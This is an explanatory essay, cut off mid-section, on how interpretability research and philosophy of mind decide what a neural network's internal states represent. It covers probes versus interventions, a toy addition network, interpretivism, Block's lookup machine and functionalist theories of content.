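# Reading or causal role: what establishes that a neural network represents something

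## What is in dispute when a neural network is said to represent something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units in layers. It turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as the next word or a label. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs are good, rather than from rules written by its designers. The finished weights come with no explanation of how they work, and the field of interpretability tries to supply one. Many of its findings are claims about what a network represents. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, has internal representations of emotion concepts. Other researchers have claimed that networks represent the position on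 a game board, the grammatical number of a noun or the truth of a sentence.

To represent something is, roughly, to stand for it, as a street map stands for a town. The map stands for that particular town because somebody drew it for that purpose, but nobody assigned meanings to the numbers inside a trained network. A claim that some of those numbers stand for an emotion or a chess piece therefore needs a defence. Researchers have two main ways to defend it. They can read the supposed content off the numbers, or they can change the numbers and watch what the network then does. The two checks can disagree, and it is then not obvious which to believe, because philosophers have never agreed on what makes an internal state be about anything.

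### Activations, probes and interventions

While a network processes an input, each unit takes on a number called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, such as (5, 9, 4) for a layer of three units. A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a separate vector for every token at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore uses the letter h for an activation vector, with one index for the layer and another for the token's position.

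One can picture a vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. Measuring along a direction in that space means multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. With the weights (0, 1, −1), the vector (5, 9, 4) gives 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. Many researchers suspect that networks encode properties in directions rather than in single units. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with gender, grammatical tense, sentiment and honesty.

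A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from another network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know the property, record the activations, and fit the probe to them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain that the probe should be simple, usually just a weighted sum, because a complicated probe might compute the property itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

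An intervention alters activations partway through the computation and lets the rest run. Li and colleagues recount a well-known case that used both reading and intervention. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found by reading its activations that one unit tracked whether the review was favourable. They then intervened on that unit while the network wrote text. The results agreed with the reading, since the network produced negative reviews when the unit was held at zero and positive ones when it was held at one.

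Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that interpretability researchers blur the two when they use "feature" sometimes for a neuron or a direction inside the network and sometimes for the fur or the dog's head in the picture. One can ask which part of a network is the vehicle and what its content is. Both questions rest on a more basic one about what ties a vehicle to its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe this as the search for a theory of content, which would explain what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

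### An addition network with an idle unit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs the total. In between sit three hidden units; call them A, B and C. The weights make them compute the following:

- A = x + y
- B = x + y + z
- C = z
- output = 0 × A + 1 × B + 0 × C

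On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, unit A holds 5, B holds 9 and C holds 4. The output is a copy of B, so it is 9.

A probe trained to read x + y from unit A has nothing to learn, because A's activation equals x + y on all 1,000 possible inputs. In information theory, the mutual information of two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H, the entropy, is the average surprise at learning a value. If all digits are equally likely, x + y has an entropy of about 4.03 bits. Knowing A removes all of it, so no probe on any network could do better.

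Then intervene. Set A to 0, or to 500, and leave B and C as they were. The output is still 9, because the weight on A is zero. A more pointed test borrows a value from another run. On the inputs 4, 5 and 6, unit A holds 9. Suppose the network worked as a person might, by adding x and y and then adding z to the result. Putting that 9 into A during the run on 2, 3 and 4 should then give 9 + 4 = 13. The network gives 9. (Swaps of this kind are the basic tool of causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.)

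Someone who relies on the probe will say that A represents the sum of x and y perfectly, while someone who relies on the intervention will say that A represents nothing to this network, because the network would behave exactly the same without it.

Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the example shows that information can be read perfectly from a network yet have no effect, but not how often training produces such cases. It is easy to imagine something similar in a real network, though. Li and colleagues describe a layer with two parts, one containing a model of the world and the other supplying all the input to later layers. They add that in a layer with many dimensions, it would be no surprise if a linear map picked out a simple fact about the world that the rest of the network never uses.

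In the little network, a probe can also get x + y from B and C together, along the direction (0, 1, −1), because B − C = 9 − 4 = 5. A researcher can raise this second reading from 5 to 6 in two ways. Raising B to 10 raises the output to 10, just as increasing x + y by one would, but lowering C to 3 leaves the output at 9. So even the causal check has no definite result until the researcher specifies which activations make up the vehicle and how to change them.

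### Evidence for a content and what gives a state its content

Geiger and colleagues clearly prefer their own causal method to probing. In probing, they write, "information content is established through purely correlational properties", whereas in their method causal properties establish it. But "establish" has two senses. It can mean giving evidence of something that is already true, as when a blood test establishes that a patient has an infection, or making something true, as when a vote establishes who is president.

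The *epistemic* question about representation is what counts as evidence that a state has a certain content, and the *constitutive* question is what makes it have that content. The philosopher David Lewis separated the two in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis used the interpreter only to dramatise the constitutive question, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and was not asking how anybody could discover Karl's beliefs.

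*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) treats whether language models have degrees of confidence as a separate question from whether the usual techniques measure them. One such technique is to ask a model the same question a hundred times and count how often it gives the same answer. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. Because they keep the two questions separate, they can also hold that the published measurements may be generally false even if models do have degrees of confidence.

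People merge the two questions partly because each check resembles a philosophical theory of content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sorts these theories by the principles they rely on. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is close to what a probe measures. According to use principles, content depends on what the state causes, which is what an intervention measures. Despite these resemblances, researchers can use probes without accepting an information-based theory, or interventions without accepting a use-based one.

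Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, so for them an intervention examines what gives the state its content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes it as a natural functionalist suggestion that part of a network gets its content just by standing in the right causal relations. But a person can use interventions without accepting this view. Teleosemantics, in its classical form, ties a state's content to the function that its history has given it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the view through Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that a lightning strike creates by accident. Swampman's inner states have the same causal organisation as an ordinary person's, but on the classical view they have no content because they lack the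 right history.

The same could happen with two networks that have identical weights, one produced by long training and the other by a random number generator that happened to hit on the same values. Every intervention will give the same result in both. A strict teleosemanticist will say that only the trained network represents anything, but can still use interventions to find which of its parts perform the functions that training selected them for. Landau and Keren, who stress function and history, recommend causal analysis for identifying the vehicles of representation in networks.

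Interpretivists, who hold that a system has the mental states that the best interpretation ascribes to it, also have no reason to reject causal evidence. Lewis's interpreter knows how the physical states of Karl, the person being interpreted, depend on one another causally and counterfactually, as well as how Karl moves. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also relies on interventions, but without making content depend on interpretation. For Yetman, a state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes robust behaviour possible, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman treats interventions as the practical way to test whether these conditions hold.

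Using probes also doesn't commit a researcher to a view of what representation is. A functionalist can train probes on every layer to find places worth intervening on, and can also learn from the probes that fail. For example, no probe can recover x + y from unit C, because C depends only on z. This rules out C as the unit that passes on the sum, without anyone having to change an activation.

The two questions are still not wholly independent, because how much weight a piece of evidence deserves depends on what one thinks it is evidence of. Someone who thinks content is a matter of information will consider the failed intervention on A irrelevant, while a functionalist will consider it nearly decisive. So people can agree on every activation and output of the addition network and still disagree about what A represents.

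### Four aspects and three levels

Much of the disagreement may come from the word "representation" itself. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by a group from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes four things people may mean by it.

An internal state *carries information* about something if the state depends on it statistically. The information is *useful* if it bears on the system's goals. A rat in a maze may have states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it reach the cheese but would help if it were looking for a place to climb out. Information is in a *usable format* if later processing could extract it. Signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to tell a cup from a shoe, but it is too tangled for a linear decoder to extract. A state is in *actual use* if it makes a causal difference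 to later processing. The table applies these four tests to the addition network and the two animal examples.

| Internal state, and what it might represent | Carries information | Useful | Usable format | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A: x + y | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unit B: x + y + z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Output of the retina: which object is in view | yes | yes | not for a linear decoder | yes, after further processing |
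| A linearly decodable state in a rat seeking cheese: wall texture | yes | no | yes | open |

Unit A passes three of the four tests. The sum of two of the three digits is relevant to computing the total, and no format is easier to use than the bare number.

Baker and colleagues then group the ways scientists speak of representation into three levels. At Level 1, representations as information, any state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate therefore represents their excitement, and A represents x + y. This is the loosest sense, and it is common in machine learning. It lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of different encodings without first settling a philosophical argument. But it counts too many things as represented. If all digits are equally likely, A's activation has a correlation of about 0.82 with the full total x + y + z, so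 at this level A also represents the total, though less precisely. Level 1 also cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but their visual states carry as much information about its position as before.

Level 2, representations as usable, adds that the information must be useful, in a usable format, or both. Studies that train linear decoders on brain activity or on a network's layers usually belong here. They offer what Baker and colleagues call "how possibly" explanations, accounts of how a system could be doing what it does. At this level, a representation can be mistaken. If the job of a brain area is to pick out faces, its response to an electrical socket that looks like a face is an error. Unit A still qualifies at this level, so meeting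 the Level 2 standard does not show how the network actually arrives at 9.

Level 3, representations as used, excludes A but keeps B. Explanations at this level concern how the system actually works, and researchers usually support them with interventions. This stricter standard also has problems. It excludes what a person stores when they learn a foreign phrase by sound alone, which doesn't affect how they respond to the language yet but will once they have learned more of it. A causal effect also doesn't establish what a state represents, or that it represents anything. Neuroscientists have known for decades that one region of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap of its tongue, but they still dispute whether its activity means "food" or "small moving thing". A stroke would also affect the snap, without representing anything. The philosopher William Ramsey,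 whom Yetman quotes, made a related complaint about neural network research. He argued that if every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, calling something a representation no longer explains anything.

Baker and colleagues insist that each level suits a different kind of research and that the later levels are no more correct than the earlier ones. An engineer who wants to reuse a trained network for a new task needs only to know that the right information is there in a convenient form. For that purpose A is a good representation of x + y, and the engineer, or the probe, is its user. Someone who wants to change the network's answers by editing its activations needs Level 3, so A is of no use to them.

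This seems right as an account of how scientists use the word, but it does not justify switching levels partway through an argument. A small, informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference gives weak evidence that researchers are tempted to do so. The group asked visitors to its poster at which level they thought about representation and at which they published. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. A researcher who thinks of representations as used, but publishes evidence only that they are usable, will easily write the word in one sense and understand it in the other.

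Baker and colleagues think it matters little in neuroscience which of the three is *really* representation, since several notions are useful there. They think such questions matter more when much depends on whether something really has a property, such as being in pain or being responsible for a crime. They also grant that theories of belief, understanding and consciousness often require more of a representation than any of their levels provides.

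## Does interpretation fix what an internal state is about?

Many theories of belief start with the whole person and consider internal states only later, if at all. One is interpretivism, which holds that a system's beliefs depend on the best overall interpretation of it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the best-known versions. They disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use, what makes one interpretation better than another, and whether the system's internal workings matter.

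### Three interpreters

Davidson's interpreter, introduced in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), tries to understand people whose language nobody has translated. Suppose one of them, Kurt, says "Es regnet". The interpreter knows neither what the words mean nor what Kurt believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson rules out detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions as evidence, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, from the sentences Kurt holds true and the circumstances in which he does so. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, one can know that somebody holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses.

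If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true whenever it rains near him, the more natural reading is that it means that it is raining, but it could also mean that it is snowing, with Kurt wrong every time. Davidson excludes readings like the second with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats speakers as consistent and mostly right, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs. The interpreter also needs a finite set of rules that gives the truth conditions of all Kurt's sentences. The best interpretation is the one that best balances true beliefs with manageable rules, regardless of what is inside Kurt's head.

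Lewis thought that this put too much weight on language and too little on what people do. His own interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and must satisfy six principles together. Two of them do the most to determine what Karl believes and desires. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for his behaviour, so that what he does has the highest expected utility of his options. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, mistakes included. Neither principle is enough alone. If Karl takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may think that umbrellas attract rain and want to get wet. Both explanations make the action rational, but nothing in Karl's life has given him a reason to believe that umbrellas attract rain.

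The other four principles concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truthfully, and fairly simple rules should generate the meanings of their sentences. What Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal his beliefs, and these should be the same whether stated in his language or ours.

Lewis gives the interpreter all the wiring of Karl's brain, but the six principles make little use of it. They mention movements, dispositions to speak and a history of evidence. The wiring matters more in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where Lewis interprets a whole kind of system at once. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. The state still counts as having that number there in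 a defective 58C, even if it does something else.

This gives interpretivism a way to assign contents to internal states, and it allows those states to misrepresent. In the addition network from the previous section, for example, the output is a copy of unit B. A researcher sets B to 10 while the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If B represents the total in ordinary runs, then on Lewis's approach it still does so here, and it misrepresents the total as 10 when it is 9.

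Dennett's interpreter is anyone who wants to predict what a system will do. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes Dennett's three strategies, or "stances", for doing this. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its physical make-up or from its design, but both are too complicated in practice. It is much easier to take the intentional stance and treat the computer as an opponent that knows the rules and wants to win. For Dennett, to believe that p is to be a system whose behavior can be predicted in this third way, and for which p "occurs as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation".

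For Dennett, as for Davidson, the interpreter does not need to look inside the system. Someone might say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although no line of its program contains such an instruction. Dennett accepts the description if it predicts the computer's play well enough. The best interpretation can therefore ascribe a content that no identifiable internal state carries.

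Byrne objects that watching what a system actually does is not enough to interpret it. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit on a walk, give no sign of having seen it, and soon forget it. You did believe that there was a rabbit ahead, but an observer could not tell. The evidence for your belief lies in what you would have done. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you might have reported the sighting. Byrne thinks this defeats Davidson's and Dennett's views, because no ordinary observer knows such things. Lewis avoids the problem by including counterfactual facts in the data. With a neural network, a researcher can collect many of these facts by running it again from the same point with a different continuation. This is partly why interpretation from computational facts, the project of *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more practical than interpreting Karl.

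### When a pattern in behaviour is real

Dennett's "True Believers" contrasts two views of belief. On one view, whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about their insides, like whether they have a certain virus. On the other, it is like whether they have style, which seems to depend on who is judging. Dennett wanted belief to be objective without being a thing in the head, and in "Real Patterns" (1991) he used data compression to explain how it could be.

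Suppose an image has ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the image consists of alternating black and white squares, each ten dots wide, a much shorter message can describe it. If noise has flipped some of the dots, the sender can still describe the squares and then list the corrections. On Dennett's test, the pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

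The cost of the corrections depends on the noise. A simple method is to give the position of each wrong dot, which takes 10 bits, since ten binary digits can number up to 1,024 positions. A better code takes advantage of the fact that most dots are right. If each dot independently has a chance p of being wrong, the lowest possible average cost per dot is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

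At 1% noise, it takes about 6.64 bits to encode a wrong dot and about 0.0145 to encode a right one. Nine wrong dots and 891 right ones therefore take about 60 + 13 = 73 bits.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list their positions | Lowest average cost in bits | Saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
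| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

A description that uses the pattern must also specify the squares, so it stops saving bits a little before the noise reaches 50%. At 40%, for instance, the corrections take about 874 bits and leave only 26 for the squares. At 10%, someone who knew only the simple method would save nothing and might wrongly conclude that there was no pattern. Dennett's test therefore depends on whether a shorter description exists, not on whether an observer has one.

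Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns like this in what people do. In a story from *True Believers*, excerpted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle competes with an Earthling at prediction. The Earthling hears a woman on the phone ask her husband to pick up some wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a man and a bottle in it. To a Martian with no idea of beliefs and desires, this success would look like a miracle. The prediction would still come true if the husband took a different road or stopped at a different shop, because the pattern doesn't depend on these details.

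The step from images to people is only an analogy, though. There is no agreed way to encode a person's behaviour in bits, so we can't calculate how many bits we would save by describing it in terms of beliefs and desires.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply the idea to grammar in language models. People believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to this belief, but it is still useful for prediction. Futrell and Mahowald think the structures linguists describe could be real in the same way, without matching any single mechanism in a brain or a model. Millière, a commentator on their work, suggested that they underrate what research on mechanisms could reveal about how a model solves a linguistic task. They are also keen on that research but doubt it will give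 clean answers. If they are right, failing to find a vehicle for a grammatical rule is only weak evidence that the model lacks the rule.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

W. V. Quine, whose work inspired Davidson's, imagined a translator who hears the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" if the translator adjusts the translation of other words to match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* draws the lesson that there is never one unique, correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

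The addition network has the same problem. On the natural interpretation, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 stand for those digits and the output 9 stands for their total. On another, each input digit d stands for 9 − d, and each value T of unit B or the output stands for 27 − T. The inputs then stand for 7, 6 and 5, and the output for 18, which is again the correct total. This works for any input digits x, y and z, because (9 − x) + (9 − y) + (9 − z) = 27 − (x + y + z). Both interpretations make the network right about all 1,000 sums, so charity gives no reason to prefer either.

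Davidson thought that such choices were harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. People can record the same facts with different numbers if everyone keeps track of the scale. Lewis also accepted some indeterminacy when no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two *perfect* interpretations could ascribe different beliefs. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, they would only have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

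For the addition network, the missing constraint might be a connection between the inputs and something outside the network. If a camera supplies the inputs and a picture of a two always arrives as 2, the second interpretation would have the network misreading nearly every picture. Without any such connection, nothing favors one interpretation over the other. Lewis's postscripts offer two ways to handle ties. One can ascribe only what the interpretations agree on, which here is that B stands for the sum of three quantities, one for each input. Or, "more daringly", one can ascribe everything that any of them does, so that B represents both 9 and 18. The cautious option seems better here because it claims no more than the evidence supports.

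### Why a probe is not an interpreter

Under interpretivism, a state doesn't represent something merely because a decoder can extract it. Take unit A of the addition network, which holds x + y, always a whole number from 0 to 18, and has no effect on the output. A flexible enough decoder could read off whether the value is even, prime, above 9, and so on. There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways of sorting the 19 possible values into "yes" and "no", and a decoder could learn any of them perfectly. Someone who equates content with decoder output has to say that A represents all of these properties. An interpreter who wants the best account of the whole network can say that the network adds three digits, which describes everything the network does without mentioning A.

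An interpretation also has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein stress in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the two are "a package deal" for interpretivists. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A probe that sorts sentences into true and false captures at most the beliefs, and its designer chose in advance which property to look for.

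Goldstein and Levinstein add that on this view a system's inner states are not directly relevant to whether it has beliefs. So for a follower of Davidson or Dennett, a probe's output is at best indirect evidence, useful if it helps to predict behaviour. It could count for more on Lewis's version, because his postscripts suggest that the best scheme should identify certain attitudes with certain physical states, and a probe might help to find which ones.

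### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that behaves intelligently but, in his view, has no intelligence. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line.

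This is a serious problem for anyone who interprets from behaviour alone. The machine's answers fit a sensible person's beliefs as well as that person's own answers would. The pattern also easily passes Dennett's test, because a description of what such a person believes and wants is far shorter than the list of conversations. Dennett and Davidson therefore seem to have to ascribe beliefs to a machine that only looks up its answers in a list.

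One reply is that nobody could build it. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well must use a more compact method. Trained networks sometimes learn one. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data it had learned a general method, and further training then removed the memorised answers.

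Good behaviour on new cases is strong evidence that a system is not a lookup table. But Block objects to a claim about what intelligence *is*, so it doesn't matter to his argument that the machine is too big to build.

Another reply is to tell the interpreter more about how the system works inside. Byrne discusses a similar case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body with no brain, using an enormous list of what a typical human would do in each situation. If facts like this disqualify a system from having beliefs, Byrne says, the interpretivist can give those facts to the interpreter. (Byrne is not sure that they do. If the computer were small enough to fit in the skull, its location at least should make no difference.) But an interpretivist who cares only about prediction has no reason to treat any inner fact as disqualifying.

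Lewis's later version does give a reason to think that Block's machine lacks attitudes. It treats an attitude as a state with a certain causal role, and no single state of the machine plays the role of believing that it is raining. Because each conversation has its own entry, altering one stored line about the weather would change only the conversations that contain it, whereas changing a person's belief about the weather affects what they say and do in many situations.

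Interpretivism also risks ascribing too much to very simple systems. Explaining the intentional stance in Philosophy Now, Dennett includes a thermostat, which "wants" to keep a certain temperature and updates its "belief" about the current one. One could even say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way gives us no predictive power we did not already have. The same reasoning counts against ascribing beliefs to the addition network, since "output = x + y + z" already predicts everything it does.

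The thermostat is harder to dismiss, and Dennett doesn't draw a sharp line below which belief stops. That fits the calculation for the 900 dots, where the saving shrinks gradually as the noise increases. Without a sharp line, saying only that a system has beliefs may tell us very little about it.

### Whether content explains anything

If Karl's belief that it is raining consists only in the fact that an interpreter would ascribe it, it is hard to see how the belief could make him pick up an umbrella, since his muscles respond to nerve signals whatever an interpreter would say. The answer depends on how seriously one takes the interpreter. In Byrne's definition, someone has a belief if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute it. Because this interpreter also has beliefs, the definition presupposes facts about belief, and Byrne concludes that it does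 not tell us what belief consists in.

Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist in this sense, because Lewis's interpreter is only a dramatic device. In Lewis's theory, a belief is a physical state and causes whatever that state causes. The best scheme determines which belief it is, just as the design of the 58C determines which hardware state counts as having 6099241494 in register 17. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A boat can capsize because its centre of gravity is too high, even though the centre of gravity is not a removable part of the boat.

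These replies explain how a state with a content can cause something. They do not show that its *content* helps explain anything, and the philosopher Frances Egan argues that it doesn't. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument before replying to it. When neuroscientists say that activity in part of the brain represents faces, they could equally have chosen "face-like shapes" or "two dots above a curved line", since the activity correlates with those too. They choose "faces" because it shows readers why the research is interesting. Egan calls this a gloss. The theory proper consists of the mathematical function that the brain area computes, the algorithm, and facts about what the area's activity reliably correlates with. Egan's view differs from interpretivism, in which the best interpretation makes an ascription true, because she holds that scientists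 choose a content to suit their purposes and that the explanation is complete without it.

Others study the usefulness of talk about representation without deciding what representation is. *The Brain Abstracted*, as Chirimuuta explains in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, treats such talk as a simplification that lets neuroscientists connect a neuron's firing with an object in the world and ignore the long chain of causes in between. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* makes a similar proposal. Some cells in a rat's brain fire according to where the animal is, but their firing also correlates with the direction it is about to turn. Scientists call them representations of place because singling out the correlation with place helps them model how the brain works.

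Heemskerk goes further and argues that content can belong to the explanation itself. The evidence comes from a 2017 experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao on how brain cells in macaque monkeys respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as hairline and eye position) and 25 for its appearance (such as skin texture and colour). Each cell's response depended on a weighted sum of these numbers. In a simplified version with one number for each property, a face might score 3 for shape and 7 for appearance. A cell with the weights (1, 0) would then respond with 3, and a cell with the weights (0, 1) would respond with 7. Both cells compute a weighted sum, but according to Heemskerk, they differ in Chang and Tsao's theory because one represents shape and the other represents appearance.

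Egan could answer that different weights define different functions, so the cells already differ mathematically. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the weights it has. This reply is not very convincing, because two functions can differ without a mathematical reason for the difference.

Heemskerk has a better argument against settling everything else by correlation. Faces are correlated with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face. Heemskerk narrows down the possibilities by asking what the system can detect and what its later stages can decode. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, a researcher can easily tell the two apart. But if all the neurons that receive its signal treat any rate above 50 as 50, the rest of the brain cannot, and Heemskerk would not count the difference as part of the content.

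By this standard, Chang and Tsao's evidence is incomplete. They showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells. The brain may decode the cells in the same way, but Heemskerk says that this hypothesis needs further testing. The cells represent precisely defined measurements of shape and appearance, so the reply does not justify the label "face", and Heemskerk agrees with Egan that calling them representations of faces is a gloss. Many everyday labels that researchers attach to directions in a neural network may also be glosses.

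If Heemskerk is right, the limits on a state's content come from what the system can detect and decode. These are facts about causes and effects that would hold even if nobody ever interpreted the system.

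## Does causal role fix what an internal state is about?

What a system can detect and decode depends on causes and effects, and functionalists define mental states in the same terms. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the example of pain, which tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to cause wincing, anxiety and a desire for it to stop. If a silicon-based Martian has a state with these causes and effects, the Martian can be in pain without having any nerve cells.

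This definition mentions anxiety and desire, which also need definitions, and a definition of desire will in turn mention beliefs. Lewis avoided this circularity by defining all these states at once.

### Defining states by their places in a theory

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, begins with a detective who announces in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Nobody in the room has heard these names before, but the detective describes what each of the three did. For instance, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of nobody else, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This follows from the facts and from the way the detective introduced the names.

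The same method works for mental states. Take a very small theory of two of them, thirst and the belief that there is water in the glass:

- Going without drink causes thirst.
- Light from a glass of water entering the eyes causes the belief that there is water in the glass.
- Thirst and this belief together cause reaching for the glass, and neither does so alone.

We can replace each mental term in the theory with a variable and say that some state fills each place. There are states x and y such that going without drink causes x, light from a glass of water entering the eyes causes y, and x and y together cause reaching for the glass, though neither does so alone. This statement contains no mental words, and philosophers call it the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. If T[t] is a theory that introduces the terms t, its Ramsey sentence is ∃x T[x], and Lewis defines t as the one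 set of states x that makes T[x] true. If a physiologist finds that in humans brain state N₁ fills the place of x and N₂ that of y, then human thirst is N₁ and the belief is N₂.

A serious theory would contain everything people commonly know about how mental states affect one another. Lewis requires only most of it to be true, so the theory can contain a few mistakes. But if no states come close to filling the causal roles it describes, its terms refer to nothing. Lewis was inclined to say the same if two different sets of states fill the roles equally well, because then the roles have no unique occupants.

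One can use this method to test the theory that the addition network first adds x and y and then adds z. If the theory is right, there should be states s and t such that x and y determine s, s and z determine t, and t determines the output. Unit A equals x + y, and the output copies unit B, which equals the total of the three digits, so A and B seem to fit the roles of s and t. The theory requires five causal links (x to s, y to s, s to t, z to t, and t to the output), and the network has all of them except the one from A to B. Lewis admits that it is hard to say what counts as coming close to satisfying a theory, but counting links is clearly not an adequate measure, since the missing link is the one that would make A a step in the calculation.

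### Content from inference

So far the method distinguishes beliefs from desires, but we also need to know what makes a belief about water rather than gold. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, distinguishes the weaker claim that a state has *some* meaning because of its role from the stronger claim that its role determines *which* meaning it has. Conceptual-role semantics is the stronger claim. It works best for logical words. A symbol means "and" if its user finds it compelling to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer p from "p and q". The view also makes sense of terms like "force" and "mass", which students learn together by solving problems because none of these terms can be defined without using at least one of the others.

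The relevant causal roles include what a thought would have caused in other circumstances, but exclude effects that have nothing to do with meaning. Block notes that happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, but that this effect would not be part of their content.

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986), an earlier defence of the view, shows what causal roles explain well. Two people who each think "I am in danger of being run over" will both leap aside, although their thoughts are about different people. If Block had forgotten his own name, he might believe that Ned Block was in danger and stay where he was. Block calls what the two leapers share *narrow* meaning, which depends only on what is in the head and explains what they do. *Wide* meaning depends on whom or what a thought refers to.

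### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The belief that there is water in the glass can be false. Any account of content has to allow for this, which is difficult to do with causes and correlations alone. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that, in one common usage, information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a representation may be false. A rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, but it is natural to say that only the thermometer has the function of representing it.

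Landau and Keren describe the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of the difficulty, the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs switch on a state in a network, and so do horses in poor light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horses cause errors. But the state correlates better with "dog or horse in poor light" than with "dog".

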